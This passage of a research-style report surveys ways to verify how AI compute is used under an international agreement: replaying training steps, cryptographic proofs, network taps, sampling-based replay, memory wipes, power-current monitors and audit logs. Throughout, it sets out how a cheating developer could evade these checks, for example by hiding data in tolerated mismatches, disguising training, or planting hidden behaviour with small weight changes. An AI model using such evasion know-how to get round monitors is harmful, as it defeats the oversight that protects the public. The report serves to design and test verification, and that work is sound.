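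The method also requires the developer to finalize the data before training starts. That rules out reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, because its data do not exist until the model produces them. This limitation matters more now than in 2023. A verifier could ask for records of the model's attempts and recompute some of them, which amounts to checking inference.

### Why two honest runs differ

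A repeated training run rarely gives exactly the same weights, even when everyone is honest. Computers store most numbers in AI models with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a common 16-bit format:

(65504 − 65504) + 1 = 1

65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 0

Near 65,504, this format can represent only every 32nd whole number. In the second line, −65504 + 1 should be −65503, but the computer rounds it back to −65504.

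An AI chip adds up many products, and different chips add them in different orders. For each group of 16 products, Nvidia's A100 generation adds the first eight, then adds the other eight to the result. The H100 generation adds all 16 at once. Software can change the order too. Variation in the order is the main source of nondeterminism, the small differences between two runs of the same computation. Each training step starts from the previous result, so the differences tend to grow.

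Verifiers usually respond by accepting any result that is close enough. Fang and colleagues found that this tolerance leaves room for cheating. If it is too loose, a developer can make small deliberate changes at every step, but if it is too tight, honest developers fail the check. Three systems published in 2026 address this problem in different ways.

### Hawkeye reproduces the chip's arithmetic

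Hawkeye removes the need for a tolerance in matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of an AI chip's work. Badash and colleagues fed Nvidia chips specially chosen numbers to find the order in which the chips add, how many digits they keep and how they round. They wrote a program that reproduces each chip's arithmetic on an ordinary processor.

Every digit matched in 100,000 random multiplications of small 16 × 16 matrices. The program covers three generations of Nvidia chips, including the H100, and does not slow the developer's training. The verifier no longer needs a copy of the developer's hardware, which Choi and colleagues had listed as an expensive requirement of their method.

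The verifier has to do the extra computation, which is slow. Imitating one H100 multiplication of two 4096 × 4096 matrices took 41 to 48 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor, depending on the number format. At 47 seconds per multiplication, repeating one second of an H100's real work would take about 38 hours. A faster version is probably possible, since Badash and colleagues had not yet optimised the program or adapted it to run on AI chips. They had also not put it into a complete model, which would require reproducing other operations, such as the attention mechanism that language models use to relate words to each other. Hawkeye is therefore best suited to settling a dispute about a few suspicious calculations.

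### OVIG compares gradients

OVIG keeps a tolerance but compares gradients, the corrections that training calculates for each weight, rather than the weights themselves. A single overall distance can hide tampering concentrated in a few weights, so OVIG looks at the whole spread of differences, from the smallest to the largest.

The customer who ordered the training first runs a short piece of it on several kinds of chip to measure how much correctly computed gradients differ, and sets the tolerance at three times that difference. The developer then trains the model, saves checkpoints and publishes their hashes. A committee later repeats the training for some intervals between checkpoints, which are drawn at random only after the hashes are published.

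Su and colleagues tested the method on four models, of which Qwen3-4B was the largest, and calibrated it on ten types of chip from Nvidia and AMD. It caught every attempt to skip a tenth of the data, reuse old gradients, train at lower precision or alter the inputs. They also simulated a developer who knew the check's tolerance and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the check allowed. With no check, this changed 86% of the targeted predictions in Qwen3-4B. OVIG reduced that to zero, even when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. A check based on the distance between weights stopped the attack when the developer saved a checkpoint at every step, but the attack always succeeded when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. The memorisation test left the attack's success rate unchanged at 86%.

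For a training run of a million steps with checkpoints every 2,000 steps, a committee of five that repeats 5% of the intervals between checkpoints adds 14.3% to the computation. That figure is for training about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights and excludes the initial calibration. The developer must store about 46 gibibytes of evidence, compared with 91 tebibytes if it saved every step.

False alarms are rare if the calibration fits the job. With the strict tolerance, before it was tripled, OVIG wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. With a tolerance set on one dataset and then tripled, it still rejected 1.1% of honest intervals on another dataset. The 5% audit checks 25 intervals, so at that rate about one honest run in four would fail at least one check. Each new kind of training job would probably need its own calibration, and under a treaty the two sides would have to agree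 on it.

OVIG was designed for customers who pay a company to adjust a model, and parts of it would work poorly between states. It discourages cheating by requiring a deposit that cheaters forfeit, which has the same weakness against states as the bonds discussed earlier. The committee also sees the data and the trained weights, so rivals would have to run the comparison on a trusted cluster like the one in Shavit's scheme.

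### AFTUNE recomputes selected blocks

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, which is designed for the same commercial setting and keeps the weights secret. A model processes data through a sequence of layers, and AFTUNE divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The developer trains on ordinary AI chips and records hashes of what enters and leaves each block. The customer later picks blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment in the developer's data centre recomputes them and reports whether the results match the recorded hashes. A block is small enough to fit into protected memory even when the whole model is not.

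The largest model that Jin and colleagues tested was Qwen3-14B, with 14 billion weights. Recording the evidence lengthened its training by 11% to 28%, with larger blocks adding less time. Checking one block took 30 seconds to two minutes. Storage is a bigger burden, since the least demanding setting produced 179 gigabytes of evidence for 2,048 training examples. At that rate, 100 million examples would produce about 9 petabytes.

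The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many blocks the cheating touches. Jin and colleagues calculated these rates for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights:

| What the developer does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a quarter of the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 87% |
| Poisons a tenth of the data | 20% of all blocks | 36% |
| Poisons a tenth of the data | 10% of the blocks where data enter | 98% |
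| Alters a tenth of the weights at a single step | 50% of all blocks | 50% |

A verifier who knows what kind of cheating to expect can get much better results with fewer checks. The last row is the most worrying for the tested-model promise, because one well-placed change might be enough to plant hidden behaviour. Smaller blocks raise the chance of detecting such a change to 75%, but they lengthen training. Ordinary rounding differences should seldom trigger a false alarm, because the changes needed to plant hidden behaviour were orders of magnitude larger in the experiments.

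AFTUNE's protected environment is housed in the building of the party being checked. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on that environment from their analysis, but Chuang and colleagues showed that a machine's owner can carry them out with cheap equipment. Under a treaty, the recomputation would therefore have to run on a machine that the developer could not reach.

None of the three systems has checked a complete frontier training run. A model with a trillion weights is about 70 times the size of the largest one tested. OVIG and AFTUNE also start from a known model and a fixed dataset, so their results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

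### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it had followed a transcript without showing the transcript to anyone or relying on a trusted cluster. The developer translates the whole computation into a very long list of equations, at least one of which fails if any operation is wrong. The verifier checks random combinations of the equations, which almost certainly reveal even a single error, and learns nothing about the numbers in the computation.

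*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a proof of training covers every step: running the model on the data, calculating the corrections and updating the weights. The developer can combine the proofs of all the steps into one certificate. The verifier doesn't have to rely on a sample of steps, so a change to even one would be detected.

Such a certificate is much faster to check than to produce. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop checked the final 4.1-megabyte proof for a whole run in less than a fifth of a second. Producing the proof took 16.8 seconds for each step of 2,048 tokens when training a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. Doubling the adapter's size raised the time to 31.2 seconds per step.

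Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on a model with 100 billion weights covers about 17 trillion tokens. At 16.8 seconds per 2,048 tokens, the proof would take one machine about 4,300 years. Ten thousand machines could finish it in about five months, but it would still cover only an adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* attributes a roughly tenfold saving to the use of adapters, so a proof covering all the weights would take the same machines more than four years. A proof for a model larger than the one in the experiment would take longer still.

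Newer work extends the method to full training. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) estimates proving times for 14 models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights, training on one 512-token text at a time, by timing each type of operation separately and adding up the results. These estimates are useful for comparing designs, but they are far from a proof of a complete training run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as substantially harder to prove than inference, which is already slow to prove. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove one token from a model with 13 billion weights.

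Another kind of proof takes less compute but shows only that a model reaches a stated score on inputs an auditor chose. The compute it needs doesn't grow with the length of the training, so it might be practical for frontier models sooner. Because it doesn't show how the developer made the model, auditors cannot use it to check compliance with the training cap.

### Runs outside the transcript

A developer that proves a model took 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train has shown that this model complies with a cap of 10<sup>25</sup>, but it may have trained another model that it never mentioned. Shavit acknowledged this when he encouraged companies to publish hashed transcripts voluntarily. He thought publishing them would show that the method works, but not that there were no other runs.

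A developer could also train a powerful model in secret, have it write millions of worked solutions, and use them as training data for the declared model. The transcript would list the data correctly, and every repeated step would match. The compute count would be right for the declared run, but much of the model's ability would come from compute missing from the transcript. The test devised by Choi and colleagues could confirm that the model had trained on those solutions, but not show where they came from.

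Shavit's scheme deals with this by starting from the chips instead of the model. The developer must provide a transcript that explains every snapshot inspectors find, even those from small experiments, because inspectors cannot tell from a fragment of weights how large the run was. A secret run on registered chips would therefore leave hashes that the developer could not explain. Inspectors would find no trace of a run on unregistered chips.

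## Checking that a data centre does only the work it declares

Suppose a developer declares that one of its data centres only runs a single tested model for customers. The verifier knows where the data centre is and how many chips it holds, but still has to confirm that the answers leaving it came from the tested model and that the chips did no undeclared work. A training transcript doesn't help, because the developer says no training took place there.

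Most proposals take measurements outside the chip, on the cables that carry data or the wires that supply power. They avoid putting monitoring software on the chips because the developer controls the chips and would not want a rival's software running beside its weights. Measuring from outside also works for chips already in service. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks for equipment that countries could install within weeks or months. He thinks acceptance will depend on the equipment costing less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

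### Recording everything that goes in and out

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Cankaya and colleagues designed a more elaborate version for the cables that link a data centre to the outside world:

1. Guards, cameras and sensors make sure that no data can enter or leave except through the device.
2. The device removes places where the data centre could hide a message. Every packet of internet traffic has a header with some fields that the sender can fill in freely, and the device overwrites these with random values. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them cannot carry a code.
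3. A processor hashes the contents of the packets and sends the verifier only the hashes.
4. The developer stores the contents for as long as the agreement requires.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer takes the matching data into a separate, secure cluster.
6. The secure cluster repeats the computation and reports whether the declared model produces the recorded output from the recorded input.

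By step 5 the developer has already committed to all its traffic, as random sampling requires, so a few thousand checks provide considerable assurance. The main burden is storage. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and each token is sent in about 200 bytes of packaging, the developer has to keep about 7 petabytes a day. Cankaya and colleagues consider even storage on this scale a negligible part of a modern data centre's costs.

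The tap makes it hard to get a forbidden model out of the building, but it doesn't stop anyone from training one there. Sending out a model with a trillion weights would create two terabytes of traffic that the developer could not explain. A very short result, such as whether an experiment worked, could still get out, and Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit is probably futile. They suggest also tapping the cables between servers and checking how much work the chips are doing.

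The device also leaves several problems unsolved. Somebody has to guard the building, because radio signals, the power line or changes in heat could carry data past the device. Customers' questions may contain anything, so they can still carry hidden messages into the data centre. The device also cannot check whether the declared work complies with the agreement.

Nobody has yet built the whole device. A simulation in ordinary software handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. This gap is less worrying because other engineers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

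### Why neither side has to trust the other's processor

Rivals are unlikely to agree on a processor that both trust, so the tap uses passive optical splitters, small components that divide a beam of light in two. A splitter runs no software, and inspectors from both sides can examine it.

The verifier relies on the hashes, so it would want to trust the processor that computes them. The developer would worry that this processor might leak the developer's secrets along with the hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fibre therefore gives the developer a copy of everything the processor sends. The developer can compute the same hashes from the original data and would notice anything extra.

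The processor could still signal by sending some hashes slightly early or late. To prevent this, a timing device that the developer controls sends the hashes on at regular intervals. Another splitter after the timing device lets the verifier confirm that the hashes have not changed.

The random values in step 2 need similar care, because whoever chose them could encode messages in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them by writing a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 elsewhere. If the developer's number is 0110 and the verifier's is 1010, the result is 1100. Neither side can control the result, and both can check through splitters that the device used it.

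Securing the cluster that repeats the computations is harder, since it has to run large AI models. Cankaya's system overview proposes isolating it from all outside networks, repeating the security-critical steps on equipment from different supply chains, and releasing only results in a format agreed beforehand. The overview acknowledges that the programmable equipment in such a cluster gives attackers more to exploit than a simple tap does.

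### Matching an answer to a model

The rounding differences that affect repeated training also complicate repeating an inference job. The same question can also get different answers because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then draws one at random using those probabilities. But the draw depends on a starting number called a seed, and a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the draw.

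*DiFR*, by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), tests whether an answer came from the declared model. The verifier runs the recorded question and answer through its own copy of the model and measures how far each token was from being the one the sampling seed should have selected. Rounding changes the choice only when two tokens are almost tied, so answers from the declared model seldom deviate far, while those from a different model deviate much more. With about 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly compressed a model to four bits per weight.

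The verifier has to allow some mismatches, and a developer could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues use tests by Rinberg and colleagues (2025) on Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, to estimate how much. A token from this model can carry at most about 17 bits. With false alarms limited to one in 10,000, a developer could hide less than 0.5% of that, or about 0.1 bits per token.

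A tenth of a bit per token adds up quickly in a large data centre. At 2,000 tokens a second from each of 200,000 chips, the leak comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip runs at full speed and the developer controls every answer. Figures in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a forum analysis, imply that Google processes only about 60 tokens a second per H100-equivalent. At that rate, copying out the model would take about 75 days, which may still be fast enough to matter under an agreement meant to last for years.

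The better solution is to remove the differences so that the verifier can demand an exact match. Inference often gives identical results if the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together stay the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that keeps results identical even when the number of requests changes, apparently with little loss of speed. A developer would also have to log which requests the chips processed together and with which settings. The verifier could then repeat the job on a chip of the same type, with taps around it so that nobody had to trust the chip.

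Exact replay can also help distinguish inference from training. A million tokens of text take up a few megabytes, whereas a single training step can change every weight in a model, which amounts to two terabytes of data for a model with a trillion weights. If every answer must be reproducible from the approved weights and a few megabytes of text, the answers cannot depend on weights that training has since changed.

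Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace the secure cluster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system for committing to a model and then proving that it produced a particular response. Anthropic lists checks on AI pacing rules as one possible use. Cankaya would switch to such proofs if they became practical, because the developer would no longer have to bring its data to an audit.

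Slow proofs can still be useful if the verifier checks only a sample of tokens. Suppose a proof takes a million times as much computing as generating the token it covers, and the data centre sets aside 0.1% of its capacity for proofs, enough to prove one token in a billion. The 200,000-chip data centre produces about 35 trillion tokens a day at full speed, so the verifier could demand about 35,000 proofs a day. A developer who falsified one token in 10,000 would have a 97% chance of being caught within a day, after sending out at most 7 gigabytes of hidden data. The proofs would still not cover work that produced no tokens.

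### Idle chips and memory wipes

Some of a data centre's chips may be doing undeclared work even if every recorded answer matches the declared model. To look for this, the verifier can repeat a sample of the declared jobs, measure how much chip time they take, estimate the total for all the declared work and compare it with the data centre's capacity.

The accuracy of the estimate matters. If declared work accounts for 80% of the capacity of the earlier cluster of 10,000 H100s, the other 20% could reach the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold in about five months. If it accounts for 95%, the rest would need about 19 months. Honest data centres also have idle chips, for example when customers are asleep. The developer might therefore have to run a calculation on idle chips that the verifier can check, or show that their memory contains nothing useful.

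A memory wipe is a way to prove that chips have kept nothing from earlier work. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how it works:

1. The verifier sends a seed, and the data centre uses it to fill its memory with data that look random.
2. The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and sets a deadline of about a millisecond.
3. If the answers are right and on time, the memory must have been full of the random data, which leaves almost no room for anything else.
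4. The data centre loads the approved model again.

A cheater could keep a hidden file and try to recalculate the missing data when asked. The method prevents this by making each piece of data depend on a long chain of earlier calculations. In Amodo's tests, the processor could compute about 41,000 hashes in a millisecond, so the designers made recalculating a missing piece take at least 65,536 hashes.

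The data centre must also wipe all its memory at once, or it could move a hidden file from one device to another. That includes the memory in network switches, which Amodo has yet to work out how to wipe.

Amodo tested the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and then on H200 hardware. Based on the H200 test, it estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without the disks. Including 15 terabytes of disks, it could take more than 24 hours. The drive in the test was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 170 when Amodo filled it completely. Keeping the disks outside the monitored area may be the simplest solution, although it would mean rearranging the data centre.

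A daily 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of the chips' time, and one every four hours would take up 18%. Even the daily wipe exceeds Cankaya's ideal of 1%, and wiping every few minutes is impossible when each wipe takes 43 minutes.

Frequent wipes would matter most against training by trial and error, which consists mostly of inference. A developer could use monitored chips to produce the model's attempts and a much smaller undeclared site to calculate the updates. Because of this, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that the existing prototypes would hardly slow training at all. It offers three targets and argues that meeting any one of them would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

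| Target | What it would make difficult | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Account for more than 95% of the computing | Producing the attempts on monitored chips | No robust demonstration when the analysis appeared |
| Wipe memory every few minutes | Keeping an updated model on those chips | About 43 minutes, without disks |
| Limit hidden data to 0.01% of output | Sending the attempts to the other site | About 0.5% to 1% |

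The analysis assumes that the verifier also limits each rack of servers to about 100 kilobytes per second, which is enough for text. At that speed, even a small 3-gigabyte model would take eight hours to load, so a wipe every few hours would interrupt the loading. The target is a wipe every few minutes in case developers find ways to split models into smaller pieces.

In a later edit, the author was more optimistic, judging that these measures could be ready at short notice and that prototypes of some would probably appear within months. Meeting a target might slow training for a year or more, but AI that does research could shorten the slowdown by inventing training methods that need less communication. This is a serious weakness in a device meant to control AI research. It affects the two targets that assume training requires moving a lot of data between machines. The 95% target is the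 most attractive of the three because it accounts for the computing itself, which would limit hidden work of any kind.

### Watching the power supply

Taps record only what passes through a cable, but a chip draws electric current whenever it works. Different jobs also load a chip differently. A model's speed depends mainly on the chip's arithmetic when it processes a prompt, and usually on the chip's memory when it generates an answer.

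Engineers have for years used power measurements to identify jobs on supercomputers, but they assumed that users had nothing to hide. The 95% accurate classifiers that Ansari cited in April relied on the same assumption. Two studies, both summarised in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), have since tested classifiers against operators who disguise their training. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from a chip's current with 97% accuracy, even for families of models that were new to the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using the chips' self-reported measurements.

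Both classifiers caught most of the disguised training, but did much worse against some disguises missing from their training examples. Detection fell to 43% in one case for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, and to between 48% and 88% for Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp used a second test to raise their detection rate back to at least 98%. A verifier who relies on examples of cheating has to keep anticipating new disguises.

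Kimpson instead fitted a model only to permitted work and had it flag anything that looked different. A probe clamped around the power supply of one H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, ran inference or trained models. Some of the training was disguised in one of five ways. The model checked five seconds of current at a time.

It flagged at least 99.9% of these windows when they contained prohibited training. Kimpson then ran it continuously on a day's recordings in which 188 short episodes of training alternated with inference. It detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A conventional classifier fitted to the same chip also found all 188, so the main advantage of Kimpson's method is that the verifier can start without first collecting examples of cheating.

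The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the verifier leaves out something harmless, the mistake is easy to notice. When Kimpson removed idle time from the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. But if the developer secretly trains during the recording, the monitor can end up treating training as permitted, with no sign that anything is wrong. In one test, Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the half-hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold, and the monitor then completely missed one form of hidden training.

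Running some known training to see whether the alarm goes off would have been misleading in that test, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary, undisguised training. Kimpson recommends testing with training that looks as much like permitted work as possible, and having the verifier witness the reference recording. Watching the chip isn't enough, though, since the verifier needs to know what it is computing. Taps and replay could provide that evidence during the few days of recording, and the cheaper current probe could take over afterwards.

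These results will be difficult to extend to a real data centre. Kimpson used one chip and a model with only 168 million weights, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor. A company that serves many models would have to record every kind of permitted job over several days, because the monitor flagged 29% of honest text generation on other days when its reference came from a single session.

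False alarms would also multiply with the number of chips. If each chip in a cluster of 10,000 produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour. They would probably have to ignore alarms from single chips and respond only when many chips looked suspicious at once, as would happen in a large training run.

An alarm shows only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Undeclared test programs that involved no AI, such as plain matrix multiplication, kept Kimpson's monitor in alarm almost continuously. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation rather than an accusation. Replay needs a similar procedure, because a mismatched hash may result from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for common false alarms beforehand and to agree on how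 much more the developer must disclose at each stage of an investigation.

### The first pilots

Kimpson's measurements came from a chip hosted by Amodo Design, which is also building one of the first pilots of the wider system. Amodo says the pilot will combine network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing is testing verification devices on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the devices, controls Lucid's test plan and will publish the results, including failures.

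Amodo's overview of the two pilots gives no results from either. The memory-wipe estimates and Kimpson's recordings are useful for individual parts, but they cannot show how well a rack resists an owner who attacks all the parts together. Lucid's arrangement is the more informative of the two pilots for a treaty, because an independent team's published successes are harder to dismiss than a company's tests of its own product.

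Much of the engineering remains to be done. *Fides*, an open-source software version of a packet-hashing tap, cites a status report in which Amodo divided the work into 17 parts, rating only four as active and most of the others as not started or not on track. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology would take one to two years to get ready. That is believable for a first version, because most of the components exist, but it leaves little time for a red team to find flaws and for the engineers to fix them.

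If governments agreed to pause training before verification tools were ready, they would probably have to shut data centres down. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that inspectors and satellites could check such a shutdown, and that verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen. On this view, better tools would lower the cost of a treaty and so make one more likely.

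### Inference first, training later

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for how the United States and China could verifiably slow AI development. It recommends starting with checks that monitored chips run only approved models, and adding ways to verify training later.

The technical case for this order is strong. An approved model stays fixed, its inputs and outputs are small, and the verifier can repeat any answer separately. No method has yet checked a complete frontier training run. A commenter in the forum discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* favours the same order and suggests auditing finished models until training checks are ready. Such audits could look for dangerous abilities but could not enforce the training cap.

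Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into this first stage. She doesn't call it useless or propose going straight to training verification. She explains that inference-only checks could support a coordinated global pause on training, while checks on training would let some training continue under agreed limits.

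That difference matters because many people calling for restraint, including Amodei, do not want a complete pause. A government that wanted to keep training models, even slowly, would have to exempt some data centres from inference-only checks, which would then provide no evidence of what happened there. If verification of training isn't ready, negotiators might have to choose between a pause their governments reject and a limit on training that nobody can check.

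Inference-only checks also do little by themselves to slow research done by AI, because an approved model can design experiments without breaking the rule. Cankaya considers the use of approved models for forbidden purposes the hardest violation to detect, and wants records detailed enough to reveal it. In principle, the secure cluster could examine a random sample of the stored prompts and answers and report what share concerned AI research. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as research, and the developer would have to let a machine examine customers' conversations, even if it released only a percentage.

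AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown need not wait for such devices. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, code and computing records. Inspectors could monitor training and research as well as inference, and could start much sooner. But they would see many of the secrets that taps and hashes are meant to protect, so governments might accept them only at a few sites. One compromise would be to confine permitted training to those sites and use taps to monitor the much larger number of chips that serve customers.

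## Audit logs and disclosures of how compute is used

An audit log is a company's own record of its computing jobs. Each entry lists which chips ran the job, for how long, with which model and for whom. Inspectors who read the company's records and verifiers who repeat a sample of its jobs both start from this log. The company may have months to alter the log before anyone asks for it, so a verifier first needs a way to detect changes made after the entries were written.

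### How a log reveals tampering

In a hash chain, each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If a developer alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. The developer can correct that copy, but this changes the hash of entry 501, so the copy in entry 502 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. A computer can rewrite a whole chain quickly, so the verifier must already hold a copy of the latest hash, which will differ from the one at the end of the rewritten log.

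A chain is awkward for spot checks, because proving that an old entry belongs to it takes a hash for every entry since. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. For a log of four entries, the developer builds the tree in three steps:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives A, B, C and D.
2. It hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD.
3. It hashes AB and CD together to get a single hash, the root, and publishes it.

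The developer can prove that the third entry was in the log without revealing the other three. It shows the verifier the third entry, along with D and AB. The verifier hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result matches the published root, the entry was in the log.

Doubling the number of entries in the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A million is about 2<sup>20</sup>, so proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a log of a billion takes about 30 hashes. Web browsers already rely on logs of this type to detect fraudulent website certificates.

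Log entries are short and predictable, so hashing alone may not keep them private. If an entry has only a billion plausible values, a rival could hash them all within minutes and see which one matches. The developer therefore adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveals that number only if the verifier picks the entry.

A root published on Monday proves that the entries under it existed by Monday. A company that published one root a month could therefore fabricate the whole month's log on the last day. Hourly roots would leave much less time to invent consistent entries. The company should also post the roots publicly, so that it cannot show different logs to different verifiers.

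The earlier sampling formula assumed records of equal size, but real jobs range from a few seconds on one chip to months on thousands. A variant called a Merkle sum tree accounts for this by storing with each hash the total chip-hours beneath it. If the log contains 68 million chip-hours, the verifier draws a random number up to 68 million and follows the totals down the tree to the job that contains that chip-hour. A job that used twice as many chip-hours is twice as likely to be selected, so large jobs are hard to hide.

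### What hashing leaves open

A verifier wants a log to be unaltered, true and complete, but cryptographic hashing guarantees only that it is unaltered. A developer can still hash a false entry or leave out a forbidden training run. A Merkle tree would not reveal the missing run, because it can only show that an entry is in the log.

Verifiers can test whether log entries are true by recomputing a sample of them. To test whether the log is complete, they need outside information, preferably the number of chips.

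### Comparing the log with the chips

A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 720-hour month. If its log accounts for 68 million, the missing 4 million equal about 5,600 chips running all month. If those chips are H100s running at the usual 40% of their top speed, they could perform nearly 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in that time and would reach the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold after 52 days.

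A gap of this size doesn't prove cheating. Chips break down, are kept as spares or sit in new racks that nobody has switched on yet. If 7% of the chips were idle, which is plausible, an accurate log of working chips would have a bigger gap than the one in the example.

The comparison is more useful if the developer also logs idle time, so that the entries have to add up to 72 million. The verifier can then check whether the chips listed as idle were in fact idle. Kimpson's current probe could help, because an idle H200 looked quite different from one running inference.

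A developer could hide some of its compute use and still make the totals match by overstating how much its declared work needed. For example, it could claim that serving customers took 20 million chip-hours when it took 16 million, and use the other 4 million for something else. To catch this, the verifier has to rerun some of the customer jobs and time them. Comparing totals also requires knowing the true number of chips, including any the developer rents. Cloud companies' invoices would be a useful check on that number because the developer does not write them.

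### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, proposed that AI companies regularly publish audited accounts of how they use their compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of shutting off the chips, depends on such accounts. For example, a company that promised not to use its newest model for research could break the promise on any chips the auditors weren't watching. So auditors would have to check that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company is using no other compute.

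Lifland prefers a version of the research cap, the fourth promise listed at the start. He thinks delaying only training runs would work less well, because researchers would keep improving their algorithms in the meantime. Those improvements could produce a sudden jump in capability once a run was allowed, and China could steal them before then.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain what a company would record. Every entry gives the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

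| Kind of work | Who is responsible | What ran | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Answering customers | The customer's account or access key | Model, number of tokens and usually the transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The access key | Model, number of tokens and usually the transcript | Whether it feeds into training, and research jobs it launched |
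| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, number of tokens and usually the transcript | The work it monitors |

The links are the best part of the design because they let an auditor add up all the small experiments that an AI researcher started and find out who set it to work. Transcripts are missing only where the company has agreed not to keep a customer's data. That exception is awkward because the auditor cannot reread or recompute those conversations, and a developer could disguise research as traffic from such a customer.

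AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company would convert its various chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, estimate how much of its compute was idle, and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. Each disclosure would include:

- the methods used and an estimated error rate
- any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve
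- the conversion ratios between chips
- descriptions of perhaps 30 projects labelled as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to their compute.

A sample of 30 projects is likely to expose large-scale mislabelling but would probably miss a small amount. If a tenth of the compute under that label went to capabilities, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one capabilities project. If only a hundredth did, the chance would fall to 26%. A reader would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work from its description.

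The conversion ratios give a company some room to understate the share of its compute that goes to research, though less than one might expect. Suppose it has 50,000 H100s and 50,000 newer chips, each worth three H100s, and does all its research on the newer ones. If it persuaded the auditor to count each newer chip as only two H100s, it could report a research share of 15% when the true share was 16.9%.

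### The proposed cap

Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with two made-up disclosures:

| Use of compute | No cap | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the cap, so the total falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the difference goes to customers, which would give the company some revenue in return for slower research.

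In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any given detail of the plan. They expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a stronger regime such as Plan A. The start date looks optimistic, since the companies would first have to build the logging systems and agree on who audits them.

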